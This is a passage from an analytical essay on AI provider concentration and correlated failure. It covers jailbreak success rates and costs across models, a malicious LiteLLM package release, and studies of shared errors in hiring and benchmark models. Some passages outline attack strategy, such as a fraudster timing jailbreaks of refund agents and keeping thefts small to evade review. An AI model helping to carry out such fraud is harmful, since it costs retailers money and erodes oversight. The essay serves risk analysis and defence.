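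Geer and colleagues also distinguished redundancy from diversity. Spare machines protect against random faults, but a hundred machines with the same flaw are no safer than one if an attack can reach them all. Geer and colleagues suggested that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of enterprise model spending in 2026 at 55%, which would exceed such a cap if spending were a good measure of deployments.

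The analogy with Windows is imperfect because the worst attacks of that period were worms, which used each infected computer to attack others. A fraudster normally has to send a jailbreak to each retailer separately. That could change as agents read more of one another's messages. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on injected instructions that spread through networks of agents.

### The case for one well-defended provider

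Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts, later qualified the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He notes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and antivirus software. Diversity also requires money and expertise. Schneier thinks experts guarding one system may do better than less skilled staff guarding two, particularly since attackers can attack the weaker one.

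In the competition, attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A retailer that split its requests evenly between the two would have an average attack success rate of 4.5%, nine times as high as with Opus alone. Most attacks that beat Opus would probably beat Gemini too.

A large provider also has more evidence of an attack than any one of its customers. If a fraudster tries a suspicious message once at each of a thousand retailers, their common provider has a thousand odd conversations in its records, rather than the single one each retailer has. Once the provider has a fix, it can protect all of them at once, through the same channel that spreads a faulty update. Windows users had no such protection when the Slammer worm struck. Geer and colleagues point out that many had not installed a patch that had existed for six months.

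There is good evidence that defensive work makes models harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and worked with both companies to fix them. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. But the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

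*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varies more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. The two models with the best defences come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the leaders in enterprise spending, which fits the argument for scale. But Google, which makes Gemini, could certainly have afforded to match them, so size gives a provider the means to defend its model but doesn't ensure that it will.

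A workshop for the US Air Force reached a more mixed conclusion about standardising desktop computers. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Fred Schneider (2008) reports that using the same expertly configured system on every machine protects against attacks on bad settings but amplifies attacks on flaws in the software. The recommended remedy was to randomly change the internals of each copy, so that an attack that would otherwise take over a machine usually crashes it. This turns some integrity failures into availability failures. A refund agent can make a similar trade by stopping whenever a check fails, which makes payments to fraudsters less likely but sometimes delays honest customers.

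### Components used with every provider

Using a second provider gives the retailer at least some protection against a weakness in the first provider's model, but none against a weakness in software it uses with both. By 2014, according to Slashdot, Geer had become more worried about widely reused components such as OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained the Heartbleed flaw, than about Windows.

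LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a program call hundreds of models in the same way, so it appeals especially to firms that buy from several providers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone published two malicious versions of it on 24 March 2026 on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. LiteLLM believes the attacker got in through Trivy, a tool it used to scan its own code for security problems.

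The malicious code searched for passwords and access keys, including credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also collected environment variables, the settings that commonly hold a program's API keys. A retailer with accounts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have had all three API keys stolen at once. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on their systems.

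Accounts differ on how long the affected versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), a health-service security alert, says PyPI did not quarantine them until 13:38, almost three hours after they became available. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the software before 16:00. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the affected packages were gone from PyPI by then.

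Whether a firm was exposed depended on how it installed LiteLLM, not on how many providers it used. Firms using the official packaged image escaped because the image specified exact versions of its components. Firms that had not upgraded that day also escaped. Others may not have known that they used LiteLLM, since some agent frameworks install it automatically. A retailer that called a single provider directly would have had less reason to have LiteLLM, so adding a second provider can introduce a new common cause of failure.

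The theft was strictly a breach of confidentiality, but it could have led to both availability and integrity failures. A thief with a retailer's API keys could use up the retailer's allowance at every provider, leaving its agents unable to get answers. With a database password, the thief could change the order records the agents use to decide refunds.

### Why failure rates do not predict attacks

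In the outage calculations, failures were random, so two independent providers were rarely down together. Those calculations do not apply to an attacker who has stolen the keys to both accounts and can use them at the same time.

An attacker also chooses the target. If one of the three largest providers in Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures fails, and each is equally likely to be the one, the failure affects 32% of enterprise model spending on average. An attacker trying to do the most damage will pick the largest provider and affect 55%, or more if the attack also works on other providers' models. Successful defence at the largest provider may push the attacker towards a smaller one, so past attacks don't reliably predict the next target.

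A fraudster can save a jailbreak for the January returns season, when staff have little time to review refunds, or wait until a public outage sends retailers to a weaker backup model. The fraudster can also keep the thefts too small to stand out from ordinary mistakes.

Insurers face this problem when they try to price the risk. Trout and colleagues expect models based on past losses to lag behind AI agents, whose abilities and weaknesses change within months. They recommend that insurers use tests of current systems instead and, for now, exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model provider. For deliberate attacks, FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs are probably more informative than any failure rate, because an insurer can compare the cost with what an attacker could gain. But the estimates need frequent updating because one published jailbreak can reduce the cost for everyone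 else to almost nothing.

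## What happens when many decision-makers use the same biased model

If many organisations rely on the same biased model, the same people may get the wrong answer from all of them. The model makes these mistakes in ordinary work, whereas a jailbreak does harm only when someone uses it.

Suppose four employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and every applicant applies to all four. If the employers err independently, the chance that all four reject a given good applicant is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If they share one model that gives them all the same answer about each applicant, the chance is 20%. Out of 10,000 good applicants, the number rejected by all four rises from 16 to 2,000, although each employer's error rate is unchanged.

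The employers make 8,000 wrong rejections in total either way. As with outages, sharing a supplier doesn't change the average number of failures, but it changes how they are distributed. People affected by an outage can try again once it ends, whereas people whom a biased model misjudges gain nothing by reapplying, whether to the same employer or to another that uses the model.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to models that share components, such as training data.

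### Measuring how far failures fall on the same people

Bommasani and colleagues call the resulting harm outcome homogenisation and measure it with a ratio:

outcome homogenisation = observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ share expected if failures were independent

The expected share is the product of the separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that failures coincide as often as chance predicts. For the four employers with one model, the ratio is 20 ÷ 0.16, or 125.

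The ratio measures how concentrated the failures are, not how many people they hurt. If the shared model improved until it wrongly rejected only 10% of good applicants, half as many people would be shut out, but the ratio would rise to 1,000.

Bommasani and colleagues focus on universal failure because they think the harm has a threshold. Being refused one job or loan may not wrong a person, but someone whom every employer or lender turns away cannot take part in society as an equal. They concede that being refused most opportunities may sometimes be enough to cross the threshold.

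They then tested whether shared components raise the ratio. First they trained models on separate tasks, such as predicting from US census records whether a person has a job and whether the same person has health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on its own random sample from the same source. Sharing records usually raised the ratio, with some exceptions, but left accuracy almost unchanged, so an organisation that checked only its own model's accuracy would not have noticed the effect. The failures also clustered more by individual than by race, so a comparison of racial groups could miss them.

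The second set of tests used foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues expected the failures of adapted versions to coincide more when those versions kept more of the foundation model.

| Method | Foundation model weights kept | Ratio in image tasks | Ratio in text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only a new final layer | All | Middle | Highest |
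| Adjust a small set of constants | 99.92% | Not tested | Lower |
| Adjust every weight | None unchanged | Lowest | Lower |
| Train a new model from scratch | No foundation model | Highest | Not tested |

Contrary to the prediction, the models trained from scratch shared more failures than those adapted from the foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all picked up the quirks of the single collection of celebrity photographs they were trained on, whereas the foundation model had been trained on far more varied pictures. If so, employers who each build a model from the same small dataset could have more failures in common than employers who adapt one large model. The evidence for this is thin, since the image tasks were spotting earrings and necklaces rather than making hiring decisions.

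### Shared failures in commercial systems

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), they examined nine models from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, three each for text, images and speech. The data covered 1.7 million items between 2020 and 2022. In every setting, rival models all failed or all succeeded on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

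When one company's model became more accurate, it improved mainly on cases that a rival's model already got right. So a person whom every speech-recognition product misunderstood in 2020 would probably have benefited little from the next version of any of them.

Some of this would happen even if the companies shared nothing, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the four employers never wrongly reject the half of good applicants whose strengths are obvious, but each independently rejects 40% of the other half. Each employer still rejects 20% of good applicants overall, but all four employers reject 1.28% of them. That is eight times the 0.16% we would expect if every good applicant had an independent 20% chance of rejection at each employer.

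Toups and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain their results and concluded that human disagreement and human error account for only part of them. They also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. The models' results coincided more than independence predicts for darker skin and slightly less for lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such racial difference, which makes the pictures themselves a less likely explanation, though two doctors are a small comparison group.

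### Evidence from real job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who play like that employer's current staff. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications, and a human was unlikely to look at an application after it was rejected.

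Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. A rough calculation from the average rejection rate suggests that about 3% would have been if the decisions were independent. Of those who applied for exactly ten, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. However, that 4% is only about 21 of 522 people.

Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried those results into every application during that time. Also, 42 of the models served more than one company, so a rejection at one company guaranteed a rejection at any other that used the same model.

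When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models for the researchers, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply for jobs that suit them, in places where they can work. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that, with realistic choices of job, an applicant would need to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

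Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess of universal rejections to the shared vendor, partly because they found no excess in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and universal rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team wrote the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one might be rejected everywhere under any system. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they cannot tell how many of the universal rejections were mistakes.

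### Twenty employers choosing among language models

Employers might try to avoid the problem by choosing different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 60 real résumés and 20 language models from five companies. Each simulated employer ranked the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter.

If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the same applicants, chosen independently and at random, each applicant would have a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of getting no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and left out the other 75%.

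Mixing models helped a great deal, but much less than the number of firms would suggest. If the firms' decisions were independent, six firms would be enough to bring the excluded share below 20%. Drawing all the models from one company, or using only the latest model from each company, excluded somewhat more people.

The 20% may include résumés that were rightly rejected because they were a poor fit for the job. It is also only about 12 résumés, and the models are now old. The most recent included GPT-4o mini and a version of Claude from October 2024. The simulation is good evidence that using models with different names does not guarantee applicants separate chances, but the figure could easily differ for current models and other jobs.

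### How a more accurate ranking can leave both employers worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that employers can lose from monoculture too, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than their own judgement. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own ranking or a shared algorithm's. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate, with independent errors. The algorithm's ranking is more accurate but is the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list, and candidates accept any offer.

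The theorem needs two more conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is worth more, on average, than the second name on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

Then, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whether or not its rival does. Yet both firms would do better if neither adopted it.

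This can happen with three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. In this example, rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.15 for the algorithm's, so a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm's does so 59% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

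| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 6.17 instead of the 6.21 they would get if both used their own rankings. The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, worth 5.00 on average. When both use their own rankings, the second firm's first choice is still available more than half the time, and its hire is worth 5.27 on average.

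The loss in this example is under 1%, and only occurs if the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own ranking, and above it, both firms gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms in which the average value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking errors, the second firm loses nothing by sharing an equally accurate ranking, so the paradox disappears. The theorem shows that individually sensible choices can make hiring worse, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss.

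Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that competition should limit the damage, because a firm can gain by finding good people the shared ranking overlooks. They cite a result that, when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the maximum possible, and usually much closer to the maximum.

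Employers could also pool their separate assessments and all use the average. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, this worked slightly better than separate rankings and clearly better than an ordinary shared algorithm. It would still be a monoculture, but it would use every employer's information. However, someone would have to pay for all the separate assessments, and avoiding that expense is much of the appeal of a shared model.

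### What applicants gain from a shared ranking

The four-employer example assumes that firms reject anyone below a fixed standard and leave the job empty. Real employers usually hire someone else. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill every job, ten people get no job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do.

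*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that applicants can gain on average when every firm uses the same scores. Anyone above the cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best. When firms use separate scores, successful applicants may have only one or two offers and often settle for a firm they like less. The same number of people find jobs in both cases.

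This prediction assumes that applicants' preferences vary enough to spread them across the firms. Kim and colleagues tested it with their language models and also found that applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better when all the firms used one model.

A shared ranking also gives less advantage to people who can send many applications. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, when firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. Separate models give a good applicant more chances to escape a mistake, but they also favor anyone who has time to apply everywhere.

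These arguments depend on a fixed number of places. Banks have no fixed number of current accounts, so if four banks each wrongly refuse 20% of customers, sharing a model could leave 2,000 people in 10,000 without an account instead of 16. The same is true of speech recognition, where misunderstanding one speaker does not free up a place for another. Monoculture seems more dangerous in such cases than in hiring, the example most of this research uses.

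Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people are rejected each year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that they would be, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Their argument is fair for such an algorithm, but pymetrics scored people on how they played games, so a new qualification would not have changed their stored results.

Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. If everyone relies on the same records and always picks what looks best, a good option with unlucky early results can be overlooked permanently. They simulated repeated choices between two options of unknown quality. Society identified the better option more reliably when separate groups learned from their own experience than when everyone shared one set of results. An employer that uses its own model may hire a kind of applicant whom other employers ignore, and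 so discover that those employers were wrong.

### Whether one model is easier to correct

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines the outcomes. If four employers share a model, correcting it once helps applicants to all four, whereas separate models would each have to be audited and corrected.

The pymetrics records partly support this. Researchers could follow the same applicants across the 156 employers only because one company held all their data. An employer that sees only its own decisions cannot tell when an applicant it rejects has also been rejected everywhere else.

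But pymetrics had already audited its models, and the audit missed many disparities in individual positions. American guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani, Bana and colleagues tested each position separately, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data failed the standard for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

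The company had also tried to remove bias from each model before use. A shared model is easier to correct only if someone tests it for the right fault, at the level where decisions are made. A bad audit of a shared model is worse than a bad audit of one employer's model, because every customer relies on the same audit.

Employers may not press for a correction either. An employer that fills its vacancies with good people has little reason to complain about other good candidates it never saw. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues point out that no single organisation causes a universal rejection, and that one organisation acting alone may be unable to prevent it.

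### Training several models to avoid shared mistakes

A provider could instead try to give each customer a model that errs on different people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* when this is possible if all the models must learn from the same dataset. They distinguish two reasons why every model might fail the same person.

One reason every model may reject the same person is that the training data contain nobody like them. Suppose qualified applicants from an unusual background make up 1% of the population. A random dataset of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject all such applicants. With 500 people the chance falls to 0.7%, and with 1,000 to 0.004%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data will help, because no training method can recover information that the dataset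 lacks.

The other reason is chance in the training itself. Training usually involves random choices, which a number called a seed controls, and another seed might have produced a model that judged the person correctly. Here, training several models on the same data can help. Let q be the chance that one training run misjudges a given person, and let ρ be a limit on how often the same seed gives a different answer about that person when a fresh dataset replaces the old one. If q is below one half, then for at least 1 − √ρ of datasets,

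chance that all k models misjudge the person ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and four models, the limit is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. If the seed largely determines the answer whatever the dataset, a new seed gives the person a real second chance. The result is surprising because ρ measures consistency, which sounds like the opposite of variety.

Training methods with a low ρ need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues usually recommend giving each model its own dataset. Four such models, each with a 5% chance of misjudging a given person, would all misjudge that person only about once in 160,000 times, but training them takes four times as much data as training one. If no more data are available, splitting the existing data among the models makes each one less accurate but can still reduce the number of people whom every model misjudges. The proof of this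 benefit assumes that one of the rules the models can learn makes no errors, which is unlikely in hiring.

Most customers of AI providers use models that start from the same pretrained weights, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all possible pretrained models would lead to a 40% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, and the other half to no chance. If four employers each adapted a separately pretrained model, the chance that all four would misjudge the applicant would be 0.16%. If they all adapted the same model, the chance would be 1.28%, even if each employer used its own data.

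## Whether models from different providers make different mistakes

Employers might avoid the shared mistakes of one pretrained model by buying from rival companies, but only if the rivals' models fail on different people. More generally, how much a less concentrated market would reduce integrity failures depends on how much different providers' models differ in their mistakes.

### How shared mistakes reduce the effective number of providers

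The formula for outages assumed that providers fail independently, so the swings in the share of customers affected depended only on average downtime and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Wrong answers need one more term. Let e be the share of requests that each provider's model gets wrong, H the concentration index, and ρ the correlation between two models' errors. The correlation is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same requests. If every retailer puts the same request to its model, then

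variance of the share of retailers with a wrong answer = e × (1 − e) × [H + (1 − H) × ρ]

Dividing 1 by the term in square brackets gives the number of equal, independent providers that would produce the same swings. The first row of the table uses the index of 0.41 from Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures.

| Market | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of 0.41 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
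| Ten equal providers | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

If the correlation ρ between providers' mistakes is 0.5, replacing the present market with ten equal providers would raise the effective number of providers only from 1.4 to 1.8. Even with a thousand equal providers, it would stay just below 2, because its limit is 1/ρ.

### Agreement between models that are both wrong

Kim and colleagues, who ran the résumé simulation, also compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the other Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same option on questions that both got wrong. The chance level is how often two models would agree if they picked among the wrong options at random.

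| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | Chance level | Added by sharing a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |

Whether two models came from the same company made little difference. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the fitted rate for two models from different companies is 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. This is discouraging for buyers, because a firm seeking an alternative to one leading model will usually consider another.

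Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the software company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, compared with 97% for two Meta models, one of which was built on the other. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the Google and Writer models.

All these percentages apply only to questions that both models get wrong, so they don't measure how often both err. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and pick the same wrong option in 60% of their joint errors. If they err independently, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If they fail on exactly the same questions, those figures rise to 10% and 6%, although the 60% rate is unchanged.

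The measure is useless for yes-or-no decisions. If two agents both decide a refund request wrongly, they must have made the same wrong decision, so their rate of agreement when both are wrong is always 100%. The retailers need to know how often both agents err on the same request.

### How often models err on the same cases

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among models from Alibaba's Qwen family, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot. The correlation was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. Switching to another model from the same company therefore lowered the correlation by 0.16, and switching to another company's model lowered it by only a further 0.05.

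Estimates from other tasks vary widely. The lowest and highest figures in the table both come from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which uses 62 tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cover models that act as judges. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) covers software classification, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates. The last column applies the formula above to ten equal providers.

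| Models compared | Source | Correlation | Ten such models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| Different judges | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| Nine judges | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Different families | Liu | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Five software classifiers | *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 0.52 | 1.8 |
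| Fifteen small models | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| A cluster of eight models | *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 0.90 | 1.1 |

The studies measure errors in different ways, so the order of the rows means little. But most of the figures imply that ten models are equivalent to between one and a half and three independent ones. The Claude and Gemini result is an exception and suggests that a buyer who tests particular pairs might find one whose errors are fairly independent.

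Liu also counted how often all four models in a mixed panel gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but it happened on 3.0% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Liu concludes that models mostly have different blind spots in mathematics and partly share them in science. The contrast is not clean, because the rate was 4.0% on a set of olympiad problems, most of them mathematical. Wrong answers also coincide more easily on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options, than on the AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

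Some of the shared science errors occurred because every model applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit. A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that a shop has the same return period as most others.

### Correcting for chance

A fairer chance level has to allow for wrong options that tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, build one for 38 models on ten sets of test questions. Each model tries each question five times. For a pair of models, they take all pairings of attempts in which at least one is wrong and find the share in which both give the same wrong answer. They then calculate

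expected share = [p₁ × p₂ ÷ (p₁ + p₂ − p₁ × p₂)] × h

corrected excess = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is the average chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models. The excess is 0 at the chance level and 1 if, whenever either model is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer.

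The corrected excess averaged about 0.14. If two models each err 20% of the time and h is 0.5, the expected share is 5.6%. An excess of 0.14 then means an observed share of about 19%. Rival models therefore share more errors than tempting options alone would explain.

As with the four employers, questions that are hard for every model could account for a good part of this, because the formula uses each model's average error rate. If two models made errors only on the harder half of the questions, and each independently missed 40% of that half, the corrected excess would be 0.07, half the measured average, even though the models shared no flaw. The measure also combines failing on the same question with choosing the same wrong answer, so a high score could come from either.

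Tieman and Markou found a possible way to choose more independent models. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much patterns in one model's text helped a program compress another's, after removing the effect of how often each character appears. The corrected excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. A retailer could run this test without access to the models' weights, but nobody has yet shown that choosing providers this way reduces failures.

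Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, corrects for models choosing some answer letters more often than others. GPT-4.1 chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Two models that both rarely choose D will match more than a third of the time when both are wrong. Ding therefore used 46 GPQA questions to compare GPT-4.1's agreement with three Claude models against a chance level that preserves how often each model wrongly chose each letter.

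| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the third is not. The counts are very small. With 15 joint errors, a measured rate of 67% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 85%. The three rows also use the same questions, so they are not three separate confirmations. The models' consistency in these errors may be the more useful finding. GPT-4.1 repeated its wrong answer in about 85% of attempts and the Claude models in about 78%, so asking the same model again would rarely have exposed the mistake.

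### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models from about a dozen developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. Given each model's accuracy, if their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been right on about three questions and almost certainly never all wrong on the same one. Instead, all 15 were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five.

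When the 15 models voted, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Voting still beat 11 of the 15 models and the average accuracy of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that it does not help because the models fail together. Giving the weakest models the same vote as the strongest also explains part of the gap with Gemini. But 15 independent models of average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so shared errors substantially reduced the accuracy of the vote.

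Manrique and colleagues also report that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. They don't say how much agreement to expect by chance, which may be well above a third. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, for instance, two models guessing at random would average 67%.

The models that answered most alike were close in accuracy rather than from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone, since two models that are right 90.5% and 86.9% of the time must agree on at least 77% of questions. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence about shared mistakes than Kim and colleagues' comparison, which leaves out correct answers.

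### Why rival models might share mistakes

Models from different providers might share mistakes because they learned from the same text, learned from one another, or were trained in similar ways. They may also appear to share a mistake when their answer is right and the test is wrong.

Shared training data is the most natural explanation for models from different providers making the same mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of training text contain many factual errors and that models repeat some of them, although later training removes some popular misconceptions. Models from companies that all train on much of the public internet would pick up many of the same errors.

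The best experimental support comes from metaphors. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, from three developers. When the prompt opened like an assistant's reply, all three models most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. The researchers then trained one of the models on about a thousand example conversations. A single example of a metaphor the model already tended to use made that metaphor much more common, but a single example that called time a sandwich had no effect. Metaphors like the sandwich one had an effect only after five to seven repetitions.

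This suggests that the similarity starts in pretraining and that later training strengthens it. But the experiment looked at stale metaphors rather than factual errors, and how often a phrase appeared in the training text did not by itself predict which metaphor a model preferred. The experiment makes it more plausible that shared training data causes shared mistakes, but it does not measure how much the data contributes.

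Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, which could pass on its errors, but this is harder to test. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that different companies' models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and it warns that training on several models' outputs may add less variety than developers expect. It does not test whether errors spread this way, though the jailbreak experiments showed that weaknesses can. Ordinary test results don't show whether a model copied a rival's mistake or learned it from the same web page as the rival. Finding out would require training records that companies mostly keep private.

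The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of training methods. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The two judges shared both a training method and starting weights, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, sharing an architecture added 7.6 points to the rate at which models agreed, but models with the same architecture probably also have more training data in common.

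Flawed questions are the easiest cause to check, because a person can look at the question. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models that can read images unanimously contradicted the official answer on 8.9% of 1,500 questions, close to the rate of labelling errors human reviewers had found in the same test. Ding also found GPQA questions whose listed answers may be wrong. Of the five Colombian questions that every model missed, one depended on a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine.

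A few errors in a test's answer key can make accurate models appear to share mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models err independently. If each model truly errs 5% of the time, the test will record about 22 joint errors, but both models will have answered correctly in about 18 of them. If each errs 40% of the time, the test will record about 172 joint errors, and both models will have answered correctly in only about seven. Faulty keys could therefore produce some of the higher agreement that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models. They raise a related possibility, that some wrong options are nearly right, so more accurate models are more likely to choose them.

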